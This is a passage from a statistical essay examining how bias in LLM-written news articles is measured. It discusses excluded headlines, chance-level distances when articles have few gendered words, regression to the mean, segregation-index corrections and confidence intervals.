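The models are therefore scored on different sets of headlines, and some sets may be harder than others. A headline that names a famous woman usually makes it clear which pronouns will follow, but with one about "the company's chief executive", the model has to pick a gender or avoid pronouns. Suppose one model uses gender words only when the headline makes the gender clear, and another always uses "he" or "she". The first model is scored only on the easy headlines, while the second is scored on both kinds and looks worse, even if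 the two do equally well on the easy ones.

Scoring the missing pairs could close the gap between ChatGPT and Grover. As a rough calculation, if ChatGPT's 3,594 headlines are all among Grover's 5,671, ChatGPT's average over the full 5,671 would reach Grover's 0.2407 if the 2,077 unscored pairs had an average distance of 0.39. Those pairs have no defined distance, so any value assigned to them is a convention. For instance, if an article with no gender words were treated as evenly balanced, it would be 0.5 away from every newspaper article with only male or only female words, and an average of 0.39 would be quite possible.

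A fairer comparison would use only the headlines for which all seven models have a scored pair, and there are at most 2,818 of these. Fang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but others could run it on their published data. It would still leave out the articles from which a model had removed every group word.

This can hide a lot in stories written by newer models. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) had six models write 23,800 stories about animals and recorded whether each main character was male, female or neither. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (University of Washington, 2026). The main character had no gender in 57% of the stories and was male in 95% of the rest. The table below gives the figures for two of the models and for people who completed similar stories in a survey. Its last column is the female share after excluding stories without gender.

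| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

The human writers wrote about female animals four times as often as OLMo3, although the two are almost the same in the last column. The study's senior author, Walsh, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have "basically erased female animal characters" in the process. If models now write news in the same way, a score that drops neutral articles would leave out most of the change.

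### The same distance applied to topics

Fang and colleagues also computed a document-level score, which applies the distance to an article's topics instead of its group words. They sorted the content of all the articles into 250 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

They labelled each sentence female or male according to which gender had more group words in it, or neutral if there was a tie or no group word. A topic counted as female or male if that label came up far more often in it than expected. For example, one topic in ChatGPT's articles counted as female because it had 559 female sentences, 80 male and 473 neutral. An article's female share is the part of its content on female topics divided by the part on female and male topics together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for words.

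Fang and colleagues give examples of such topics in an appendix. The female topic just mentioned mixes art and family, and its two most relevant words are "she" and "her", so the topic score isn't independent of pronouns. A male topic is about Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis and elections. For race, a topic on Russia and Ukraine counts as White, one on Chinese politics as Asian, and one on racism and diversity as Black. If a model writing a story about Ukraine added a paragraph on Beijing's reaction, it would raise its Asian share, which is hard to describe as racial bias.

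The ranking changes considerably. The table lists the models in order of their word-level scores, with the lowest first.

| Model | Gender score, topics | Rank | Race score, topics | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2452 | 4 | 0.3163 | 4 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.2368 | 1 | 0.3042 | 2 |
| GPT-3-curie | 0.2697 | 6 | 0.3126 | 3 |
| Cohere | 0.2385 | 3 | 0.2815 | 1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.2516 | 5 | 0.3982 | 5 |
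| Grover | 0.2377 | 2 | 0.4853 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.2909 | 7 | 0.5448 | 7 |

ChatGPT falls from first place to fourth on both measures, and Grover rises from sixth to second on gender. The top four gender scores are within 0.009 of each other and their intervals overlap, so their order means little. But ChatGPT no longer has the clear lead over Grover that it had at the word level (0.15 against 0.24).

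One possible reason is that the topic score covers more articles. ChatGPT has 5,262 scored pairs for gender topics, compared with 3,594 for gender words, because an article can be about a "female" topic without containing a gender word. If ChatGPT's word-level score came from easier headlines, its lead would probably shrink when harder ones were included. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the topic score also measures something different.

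The topic score is also a problem because the researchers made a separate list of female and male topics for each model, based on that model's own sentences. A topic can therefore count as female in one model's articles and neutral in another's. Their notation suggests that the newspapers had a separate list too. If so, a model could copy a newspaper article word for word and still get a distance above zero.

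### Pronouns in the opening paragraph

A second comparison with matched news articles found much smaller differences. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) used 13,371 New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They gave six models each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, because some models had trouble producing coherent text from less. They compared the generated text with the newspaper's opening paragraph. For gender, they counted only pronouns and pooled the counts over all articles.

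The journalists used 1.71 male pronouns for every female one. The ratio was 1.64 for Falcon 7B, 1.74 for Mistral 7B, and between 1.86 and 1.89 for four sizes of LLaMA. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that all the models except Falcon exaggerate an existing male bias, the LLaMA models by around 15%. That percentage is too high, because a rise from 1.71 to 1.88 is 10%. The percentages in their table seem to be the differences between the ratios, multiplied by 100. They also give no confidence intervals for the ratios, so the small difference between Mistral and the journalists could be due to chance.

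LLaMA-7B appears in both studies, so they can be compared directly. The journalists' ratio of 1.71 means that 36.9% of their gendered pronouns were female, compared with 35.0% for LLaMA-7B, whose ratio was 1.86. The gap is about 2 points, whereas the model's averaged paired distance in Fang and colleagues' study is 23 points.

Both results can be true, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when the counts are pooled. The set-ups also differ. The first three words of an opening paragraph can include a name or a pronoun, which would indicate to the model who the story is about. Pronouns are also only some of the 40 words on the other list.

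Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues mention another possible cause of the male tilt. English writers sometimes use "he" for a person of unknown gender, and the models may do so more often than the journalists. The tilt would then come partly from pronoun usage, as well as from who the articles are about.

GPT-2 did worst in both word-level rankings above but better in a comparison by Luo, Kim and colleagues. They compared its articles on abortion and immigration with news transcripts from CNN and Fox News, and judged that the generated news was not necessarily more biased on gender and race. Their study covered only those two topics and examined tone and portrayal as well as word counts, so it doesn't overturn GPT-2's high scores. But it suggests that those scores aren't enough to determine whether GPT-2's news was more biased than human news in general.

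### Do size and human feedback reduce the score?

Fang and colleagues argue that larger GPT models are less biased than smaller ones. They credit ChatGPT's low bias scores to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly.

The gender score generally falls as models get larger, but size may not explain the whole drop. The score is 0.3201 for GPT-2 (774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.1860 for GPT-3-curie (13 billion) and 0.1686 for GPT-3-davinci (175 billion). Of the seven models, only Cohere's doesn't fit the pattern. Most of the improvement is between GPT-2 and curie, which differ in more than size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more text, and the share of pairs that were scored dropped from 60% for GPT-2 to 38% for curie, so some of the improvement may come from the change in which headlines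 were scored.

The comparison between curie and davinci is cleaner, because both are versions of GPT-3. The share of scored pairs rises from 38% for curie to 44% for davinci, so davinci probably didn't benefit from easier headlines. Its score is lower by 0.017 for gender and 0.022 for race, and its topic scores are lower as well, so size may help a little. The researchers note that the gain above 13 billion parameters is small, and advise against choosing a larger model for that gain alone.

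By contrast, the pronoun ratio of the four LLaMA models hardly changes between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. But a pooled ratio can stay the same while the gaps between generated articles and their matched newspaper articles shrink, so a larger LLaMA might still follow the individual articles more closely.

The evidence that human feedback reduces bias is weaker. It depends on one comparison between ChatGPT and GPT-3-davinci, which Fang and colleagues treat as the same model with and without RLHF. ChatGPT's gender score is lower by 0.015 and its race score by 0.011, though the two race intervals overlap. On topics, ChatGPT scores slightly worse than davinci for both gender and race. If human feedback reduced bias in general, one would expect the topic scores to fall too.

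ChatGPT also differs from davinci in that OpenAI built it on a later model, GPT-3.5, and trained it to follow instructions. The researchers' prompt was an instruction, but the original GPT-3 only continued the text it received. ChatGPT may have matched the newspaper better just because it followed the instruction to write a news article about the headline. To isolate the effect of human feedback, one would need to compare the same model before and after training with that feedback, using the same headlines and a rule for handling articles without group words.

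### No repeat on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Fang and colleagues' measurement on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) compares real news articles with articles generated by nine models, but it measures political bias. *A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias* (2025), a master's thesis, matches Euronews articles on the 2022 World Cup with versions generated by ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepAI. It relies on close reading and covers one event in men's football, so it can't provide a comparable score.

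Evidence on newer models comes mainly from fiction and entertainment. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) surveyed people in four countries on how strongly they associated 22 roles with men or women. Models that were asked the same question directly gave answers that broadly matched the survey, but the media content they wrote in the local languages included more men than those answers implied, by about half a step on the rating scale. The male share in this content was close to the 75% that earlier studies had found in film and television.

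Together with the animal stories, this suggests that newer models can still produce far more men than women when they invent characters. It doesn't show how they would do with news, where the headline often determines who appears. Anyone rerunning the news comparison will first have to decide how to count articles that avoid gender, because there may now be many more of them.

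## Chance differences when an article has few group words

Two reporters who cover the same event won't use exactly the same mix of "he" and "she". The averaged paired distance counts every such difference as a positive number, so a model can score well above zero even if it and the newspaper have the same underlying shares of these words. The average score in that case, the *chance level*, depends mainly on how many group words each article contains. For articles as short as those in Fang and colleagues' study, the chance level could be as large as some of the scores they reported.

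### Two writers with the same coin

Suppose a model and a newspaper each write an article with $n$ gender words, and each word is female or male by a fair coin flip. With one word each, the average distance is 0.5, as in the first section's example. With two words each, the articles have the same number of female words in 3/8 of pairs, so the distance is 0. In half of the pairs, the counts differ by one and the distance is 0.5. In the remaining 1/8, one article is all female and the other all male, so the distance is 1. The average distance is 0.5 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/8 = 0.375.

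For larger $n$, it helps to count the female words in one article and the male words in the other. Their sum behaves like the number of heads in $2n$ tosses, and its distance from $n$ equals the difference between the two articles' female counts. Averaging that distance and dividing by $n$ gives the chance level:

$$E|x-y| = \binom{2n}{n}\Big/4^n \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two female shares and $\binom{2n}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ items out of $2n$. Halving the chance level takes about four times as many group words per article.

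The table shows this chance level and two variations. Its values are illustrative calculations from the binomial distribution (which describes the number of heads in repeated coin tosses), not measurements of real articles.

| Gender words in each article | Both underlying shares 0.5 | Both underlying shares 0.1 | Underlying shares 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
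| 4 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Collecting more articles narrows the confidence interval but doesn't lower any of these numbers. With four coin-toss words per article and 3,594 pairs, the same number used for ChatGPT's gender score, the average would be close to 0.273, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.266 to 0.281.

Having few group words also hides real differences. In the last column, the two underlying shares are 0.2 apart. This gap raises the average distance only from 0.50 to 0.52 with one word per article, but from 0.14 to 0.22 with 16 words. Subtracting the chance level doesn't recover the true gap, since with one word per article it leaves 0.02, a tenth of the real difference.

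### How real articles differ from coin tosses

Real shares are often close to 0 or 1. A report on a women's tennis final will have mostly female words whoever writes it, so chance has little effect on the share. In the table, the chance level for four words falls from 0.27 to 0.14 when both underlying shares are 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the headline ensures that all the group words refer to the same group, the chance level is zero.

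Clustering of gender words raises the difference expected by chance. Once a reporter quotes a woman, several words such as "she" and "her" tend to follow, so 12 gender words may refer to only three people. If each person accounts for four of the words and a coin toss decides each person's gender, the chance difference is 0.31, the same as for three independent words. Twelve independent words would give 0.16. Clustering has this effect when the writer chooses whom to quote, but not when the headline determines who appears, because both articles are then about the same people.

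The chance difference also depends on the number of groups. If each article has one group word and all groups are equally common, the words in a pair of articles come from different groups two thirds of the time with three groups and half the time with two. This could be another reason Fang and colleagues' race scores are higher than their gender scores, although the chance level would be lower if one group accounted for most of the words.

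### Article length and the ranking of the seven models

The newspaper articles in the study averaged 675 words. The models' averages ranged from 208 for LLaMA-7B to 575 for Grover, so the chance level probably differed from model to model. Fang and colleagues don't report the number of gender words per article, but a rough calculation can show how much length might matter. If the generated article has $n$ gender words, the newspaper's has $m$, and both have an underlying share of $p$, the chance level is approximately

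$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

The third column of the table shows the results of this formula, assuming $p = 0.5$ and one gender word for every 50 words of text. At that rate, there are 13.5 gender words per article for the newspaper, 5.8 for ChatGPT and 4.2 for LLaMA-7B.

| Model | Average length in words | Coin-toss chance level | Actual gender score |
|---|---|---|---|
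| Grover | 575 | 0.160 | 0.241 |
| Cohere | 505 | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| GPT-2 | 373 | 0.182 | 0.320 |
| ChatGPT | 292 | 0.198 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 254 | 0.208 | 0.169 |
| GPT-3-curie | 209 | 0.223 | 0.186 |
| LLaMA-7B | 208 | 0.224 | 0.230 |

ChatGPT and the two GPT-3 models score below the coin-toss level. That level must therefore be too high for them, most likely because many headlines made it clear whether the article would be about men or women. We can't tell from the calculation how much of any model's score is due to chance.

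Article length doesn't explain the whole ranking. Grover's articles are the longest, yet it has the second-worst score, and the scores of curie and LLaMA-7B differ by 0.044 even though their articles are the same length.

Article length may explain a good part of the differences among ChatGPT, davinci and curie. Of these three models, those with shorter articles have worse scores. In the coin-toss calculation, length alone produces a difference of 0.010 between ChatGPT and davinci and 0.016 between davinci and curie. The actual differences are 0.015 and 0.017. If half the headlines completely determined the gender, the effect of length would be half as large, which is still a third of the first actual difference and almost half of the second.

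The claims that human feedback and model size reduce bias are based on comparisons of different models' scores. ChatGPT might have scored better than davinci partly because it wrote longer articles. Testing this would require the number of gender words in each scored article, since the published averages include articles that the score leaves out.

### Why "female prejudice" is so common

Fang and colleagues say a generated article shows "female prejudice" when its female share is below the newspaper's. Among pairs in which the newspaper used a female word, they found it in 56.6% of ChatGPT's articles and 73.9% of Grover's, and concluded that all seven models had a noticeable bias against women.

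But selecting pairs this way makes a fall more likely than a rise, even without bias. A newspaper article with female words has, on average, a somewhat higher female share than other articles that could have run under the same headline. A second article under that headline is likely to be closer to the average, whoever writes it. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

The effect can be strong even when a fair coin picks the gender words for both writers. In the coin-toss articles with two gender words each, three quarters of the newspaper articles have at least one female word. Among those pairs, the generated article has a lower female share than the newspaper article in 41.7%, a higher share in 16.7%, and an equal share in the rest. A lower share is therefore two and a half times as common as a higher one.

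Fang and colleagues also report the average change among the articles that fell, which was −24.5 percentage points for ChatGPT. This average is always negative because it excludes articles that stayed the same or rose. In the two-word example, it is −60 points.

For ChatGPT, 1,549 of the 3,594 scored pairs have a newspaper article with male words but no female ones. In these pairs, the female share in the generated text can only stay at zero or rise. The prejudice percentage excludes all of these pairs.

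Differences in length can raise the percentage further. Suppose the underlying female share is 0.1 for both writers and the newspaper article has 14 gender words. A generated article with six gender words has no female words 53% of the time, and each of these cases counts as prejudice. Overall, the generated share is lower in about 60% of the counted pairs, compared with 67% for generated articles with four gender words and 54% for those with twelve.

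ChatGPT's 56.6% and LLaMA-7B's 62.3% could therefore arise by chance, without any difference in underlying shares. Grover's 73.9% is much harder to explain by chance, because its articles were nearly as long as the newspapers'.

For race, the published figures allow a more direct check. Fang and colleagues found "Black prejudice" in 62.1% of the ChatGPT articles they counted. In these 1,247 articles, the Black share fell by an average of 30.4 points, for a total loss of about 37,900 points. But the average change over all 3,738 scored pairs was −1.93 points, or about −7,200 in total. The pairs without "Black prejudice" must therefore have gained about 30,700 points, which offsets 81% of the loss. The same calculation for Grover gives 38%, which is consistent with its much larger average loss over all pairs.

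### The same problem in firms, schools and Congress

Segregation researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s and call it *small-unit bias*. Their most common measure, the dissimilarity index, is the total variation distance between the distribution of a minority and that of everyone else across units such as schools, firms or neighbourhoods.

*More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* (Allen, Burgess and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of 20 people, two of them from a minority, who are assigned at random to four units. The expected index is 0.56 even though the assignment is random, because the two minority members can occupy at most two units, while the other 18 people will usually be spread over all four. *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections* (Mazza and Punzo, 2015) proves that the bias of the index is never negative.

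A study of French workplaces is closer to the news case, since workplaces correspond to articles and workers to group words. D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021), in *segregsmall*, analysed 1.04 million workplaces with 2 to 25 employees, about six on average. They measured how unevenly the workplaces employed people from outside Europe, who made up 4.1% of the workforce. The uncorrected index was 0.859, but assigning workers at random would give 0.714. Having more than a million workplaces did not remove the unevenness due to chance, because each workplace was still small.

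The bias can also create a false pattern. In an earlier analysis of small French firms, D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot (*Measuring segregation on small units*, 2017) found that the uncorrected index was higher in smaller firms. With their own method, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that segregation was unrelated to firm size, at least among very small firms. Comparing models that write articles of different lengths has the same weakness.

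Comparisons over time can also be wrong. In *Has Income Segregation Really Increased?*, Reardon, Bischoff and colleagues (2018) recalculated the results of four earlier papers with corrected estimates. Income segregation among American families had risen after 2000, but only half as much as the earlier papers had reported.

The correction reversed a conclusion about political speech. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) measures how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from the phrases used in US Congress speeches from 1873 to 2016. The data contain 287 million spoken phrases, but 508,352 of these are different, and many are so rare that one party says them more often just by chance.

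Standard estimates suggested that speech was no more partisan in recent years than in the past. The researchers assigned each speaker's party at random and recalculated. Measured partisanship was still far above zero, and it rose and fell with the original estimates. After they corrected for this, the probability of guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, then rose to 73% by 2007–09.

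Comparing averages of large groups reduces chance differences but doesn't always remove them. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, compared how groups of Twitter users used the word "children". They represented each group's usage by an average embedding, a long list of numbers that captures the words' context. They formed the groups at random, so the true distance between them was zero.

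The estimated distance was above zero, and it was larger for a 90–10 split of the users than for a 50–50 split. Bigger samples reduced both distances, but the ratio between them stayed about the same. The uneven split gives a larger distance because it makes the difference between the two group averages more variable. For 1,000 people, the variance of that difference is proportional to 1/500 + 1/500 for an even split and to 1/900 + 1/100 for a 90–10 split, which is 2.8 times as much. The smaller group contributes most of the error, just as the shorter article does in a matched pair.

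### What should count as chance?

Some analyses don't need to remove the chance level. D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot distinguish between the actual share of minority workers in a firm and the underlying probability that the firm hires a minority worker. The probabilities are more informative about the causes of segregation, but the actual shares may matter more for its consequences.

The word shares are exact for what readers of these particular news articles saw, and need no correction. But Fang and colleagues draw conclusions about the models, such as which one is least biased, and that requires distinguishing a model's tendency from chance.

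### Measuring and reducing the chance level

*Random relabelling* estimates the chance level from the articles themselves. For each pair, it pools the two articles' group words, deals them back at random so that each article gets as many as it had, and recomputes the distance. The library article from the first section has three female words out of eight and the newspaper's version has five out of eight, which gives a distance of 0.25. Together they have eight female and eight male words. Dealing these out many times gives an average distance of 0.19, and 62% of the deals produce a distance of at least 0.25, so the gap in this pair is no evidence of a difference.

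Relabelling doesn't require assuming a share of one half. If both articles have only male words, every deal gives a distance of zero, as it should. But relabelling treats the words as independent, so a better version would keep all the words about one person together. It also overstates the chance level when the articles really differ. If one article has four female words and the other has four male words, relabelling gives an average distance of 0.26, even if the two writers would produce the same articles every time. The method is therefore better for testing whether a score exceeds chance than for calculating a corrected score.

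Relabeling whole articles instead, by randomly swapping which one in each pair counts as generated, works for the average signed difference but not for the averaged paired distance. Swapping doesn't change the distance, since $|x-y| = |y-x|$.

A second human-written article about the same event gives a more realistic baseline. The distance between the two human articles already includes the effects of clustering and of reporters' choices about whom to quote, so neither has to be modeled mathematically. Fang and colleagues' data might contain some suitable pairs, since the New York Times and Reuters articles both cover most of April 2023. The two articles should be independent, so two newspapers' copies of the same agency story would not be suitable. They should also be about as long as the articles in the model comparison, or the baseline will be too low for a model that writes short texts.

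With two human articles and two generated ones for each headline, it is even possible to remove the bias from a squared distance. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the female shares of the generated articles and $y_1$ and $y_2$ those of the human ones. The product

$$(x_1-y_1)(x_2-y_2)$$

is on average equal to the squared gap between the model's and the newspapers' mean shares for that headline. Chance errors cancel because those in the first pair are independent of those in the second. The words within an article don't have to be independent. Gentzkow and colleagues use a related idea in one of their estimates. They judge how partisan a speaker's phrases are only from what other speakers said, so an accident in one person's speech can't count twice.

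*Subtracting the variance* needs only one article of each kind. Green and colleagues show that the squared distance between two estimated averages is too large by exactly the variance of their difference, so they subtract an estimate of it. For female shares $x$ and $y$ based on $n$ and $m$ independent words, the corrected squared gap would be

$$(x-y)^2 - \frac{x(1-x)}{n-1} - \frac{y(1-y)}{m-1}.$$

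For the library pair, this is 0.0625 − 0.0335 − 0.0335, or about −0.004. The negative squared distance means that the gap is no larger than one would expect by chance. An average over many pairs has to include the negative values, because dropping them or setting them to zero would bring the bias back.

The correction formula requires at least two group words in each article, and clustering makes it subtract too little. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result isn't a corrected version of the original score. In Green and colleagues' simulations, the correction worked on average for squared distances, but taking the square root afterwards left a small negative bias.

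*Length matching* makes comparisons between models fairer but does not remove the chance level. One method is to cut each newspaper article to the length of the generated one, but the opening of a news story may mention different people from the rest. Another is to draw the same number of group words at random from every article, which avoids this problem but discards data. For a fair ranking, that number has to be the same for all models, and the models should be compared on the same headlines.

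*Minimum counts* exclude pairs with too few group words, but a strict minimum leaves few pairs. Even with 16 group words per article, the coin-toss chance level is 0.14, and lowering it to 0.02 would take about 800, which is more than the total number of words in an average article in the study. A minimum also changes the mix of subjects, because profiles of people meet it more often than reports on bond yields. Gentzkow and colleagues tried something similar by excluding rare phrases, and substantial bias remained even after they excluded 99% of phrases.

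Model-based corrections make assumptions about the underlying shares. Allen and colleagues test a bootstrap correction, which simulates new data from the observed shares, measures how much the index rises on average, and subtracts that amount. This works well if the bias is about the same at every level of segregation, but the bias is largest when there is no segregation. A second correction, which treats a unit's gap as zero if it is smaller than one standard error, usually did better. With about 30 people per unit, a 10% minority and a true index of 0.225, it reduced the bias from 0.093 to 0.005. With about 10 people per unit, a 5% minority and no true segregation, the index still averaged 0.40 after this correction, down from 0.60. Allen and colleagues advise testing for random assignment first, and drawing no further conclusions if the test can't rule it out.

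The choice of correction can matter a great deal. For the French workplaces, D’Haultfœuille and colleagues compare three methods:

| Method | Index |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.859 |
| Rescaling so that random assignment counts as 0 and complete segregation as 1 | 0.506 |
| Assuming that hiring probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 | 0.760 |
| No assumption about the shape of that distribution | between 0.587 and 0.823 |

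The last method gives a range because a few workers per firm aren't enough to determine the distribution of hiring probabilities. It assumes that firms hire each worker independently, and the researchers' test didn't reject this assumption for France. Independence is much less plausible for words in a news article, because a "she" in one sentence makes a "her" in the next more likely. It is therefore safer to base a correction for text on a second article on each side than on a formula that treats each word as a separate draw.

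## Confidence intervals over a sample of articles

Fang and colleagues report a gender score of 0.1536 for ChatGPT, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1455 to 0.1617. The interval is narrow because it is computed from 3,594 matched pairs. It estimates ChatGPT's average distance over many more headlines of the same kind, and that average includes the distance expected from chance alone.

### The normal interval

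The averaged paired distance is the mean of $N$ numbers, one distance $d_i$ for each matched pair, so the standard formula for a mean applies:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - \bar{d})^2.$$

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent distances is approximately normal even if the distances themselves are not, as long as their variance is finite.

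Fang and colleagues don't publish the standard deviation $s$, but we can calculate it from the confidence intervals. ChatGPT's interval extends 0.0081 to each side of the score, so $s$ is 0.0081 × √3,594 / 1.96, or about 0.25. The same calculation gives between 0.26 and 0.33 for the other six models.

Since no distance can be below zero, the distances must be very skewed to have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If 70% of pairs had a distance of 0 and the other 30% had a distance of 0.5, the mean would be 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.23, which is close to the real figures. So ChatGPT probably matched the newspaper's share closely in many articles and missed it by a lot in a minority.

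With the standard deviation in hand, we can work out how wide ChatGPT's interval would have been with a different number of pairs.

| Matched pairs | Half-width | Interval around 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.105–0.202 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.129–0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.138–0.169 |
| 3,594 (actual) | 0.008 | 0.146–0.162 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.149–0.158 |

With 100 pairs, ChatGPT's interval would have contained the scores of GPT-3-davinci, GPT-3-curie and Cohere's model. That many pairs are enough to distinguish ChatGPT from GPT-2 (0.32), but not to rank the better models.

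The published results illustrate the square-root rule. For the 1,158 ChatGPT articles with a lower female share than the newspaper's, the interval for the average fall is about ±1.5 percentage points. When the researchers told ChatGPT to write as a journalist who believes in male superiority, it refused most requests, and only 262 such articles remained. The interval for their average fall is about ±3.3 points. The standard deviation is nearly the same in both cases (26 and 27 points), so the wider interval comes almost entirely from the smaller sample.

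Fang and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they calculated their intervals. The intervals for the scores are symmetric to within rounding, which fits either a normal approximation or a bootstrap, since a bootstrap interval would also be nearly symmetric with thousands of pairs. The two methods would give almost the same numbers.

### The article bootstrap

For the averaged paired distance, the article bootstrap redraws the $N$ scored pairs several thousand times, averages the distances each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of these averages. Each draw has to keep a generated article together with its newspaper article. Suppose a model copies every newspaper article word for word, and the newspaper's female shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every paired distance is then zero. Redrawing the generated and newspaper articles separately can match a generated article with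 the wrong newspaper article, which raises the average distance to 0.25.

One could also redraw from all 8,629 headlines and drop the unscored pairs each time. The number of scored pairs then varies slightly between redraws, but the interval is almost the same. Neither version corrects for the kinds of headline that drop out, because their distances are missing from every redraw.

In large samples, the bootstrap and the normal formula agree. For example, if 70 of 100 pairs have a distance of 0 and the other 30 have a distance of 0.5, both methods give an interval from 0.105 to 0.195.

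The normal and bootstrap intervals differ when there are few pairs and most distances are exactly 0 or 1, which is common if articles contain only one or two group words. Suppose 18 of 20 pairs have a distance of 0 and the other two have a distance of 1. The normal interval runs from −0.035 to 0.235, although a distance can't be negative. The bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0.25, so it includes no negative values.

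However, the bootstrap can only redraw pairs that are already in the sample. If all 20 distances are 0, every redraw also averages 0, and both methods give an interval of zero width. Yet if 14% of all such pairs had a distance of 1, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. With so few articles, a method designed to estimate proportions from small samples is safer than either.

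### Several generations per headline

A language model usually writes a different article each time it receives the same prompt, so a researcher can generate ten articles per headline instead of one. The ten distances provide much less than ten times as much information as one, because all ten articles share a headline and are compared with the same newspaper article. If that newspaper article has an unusual female share, all ten distances will tend to be large.

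With $H$ headlines and $K$ generations for each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{H} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{HK}},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between headlines and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between generations for one headline. Extra generations shrink only the term with $\sigma_w^2$.

Suppose the total standard deviation is 0.25, as for ChatGPT, and half of the variance lies between headlines. (The split is assumed because Fang and colleagues compared each newspaper article with only one generated article.) One generation for each of 1,000 headlines gives a half-width of 0.015. Ten generations for each give 0.011, and more generations cannot bring it below that. A researcher who treated the 10,000 articles as independent would report 0.005, less than half the correct width. Achieving a half-width of 0.005 would take about 10,000 headlines with one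 generation each.

One can fix this by averaging the ten distances for each headline and applying the normal formula to the 1,000 averages, or by resampling whole headlines with all their generations. The distances should be averaged rather than the word shares, because averaging the shares first would cancel some of the chance variation between generations and lower the score. The result would then no longer be comparable with a score based on single articles.

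### Several articles about the same event

Separate headlines can also be about the same events, and many must be, because Reuters supplied about 180 articles a day over only 21 days. Ten stories about one trial name the same judge, defendant and lawyers. If a model wrongly writes "he" for the judge in one story, it will probably do so in others.

If articles come in groups of $m$ and the distances within each group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average distance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large as for independent articles, so even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With ten articles per event and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the confidence interval is 38% wider. ChatGPT's 3,594 pairs would then give an average only as precise as one from about 1,900 independent pairs, and the interval's half-width would be 0.011 instead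 of 0.008.

When events differ in size, a *clustered standard error* handles the problem without an estimate of $\rho$:

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the events. Within an event, the deviations from the average are added before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. If every event has only one article, the formula reduces to the ordinary one, apart from a negligible difference between $N$ and $N-1$. The bootstrap version redraws whole events. Both need a fair number of events, at least several dozen, and somebody has to decide which articles belong together.

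The interval describes what would happen with more articles in the same mix of subjects. These calculations do not cover a different newspaper or year.

### Comparing two models

People often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. This test is too strict. ChatGPT's gender interval ends at 0.1617 and GPT-3-davinci's begins at 0.1604, so they overlap slightly. But the comparison should use an interval for the difference, which is 0.0150. If the two scores were independent, its half-width would be

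$$\sqrt{0.0081^2 + 0.0082^2} \approx 0.0115,$$

and the interval would run from 0.0035 to 0.0265, which excludes zero. The half-widths combine like the sides of a right triangle because the two scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at the same time.

The two models' scores aren't independent, since both models received the same headlines. If a headline makes the gender clear, both models' articles will probably be close to the newspaper's, and if the newspaper's article is unusual, both will probably be far from it. Subtracting one model's distance from the other's for each headline removes much of this shared variation and makes the comparison more precise.

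For example, suppose two models have these distances for four headlines:

| Headline | Model F | Model G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Treating the two columns as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.28 for the difference in averages. The standard error of the four paired differences is 0.04. Headlines vary a great deal in difficulty, but Model G does a little worse than Model F on nearly all of them. (Four headlines are far too few for a real interval, of course.)

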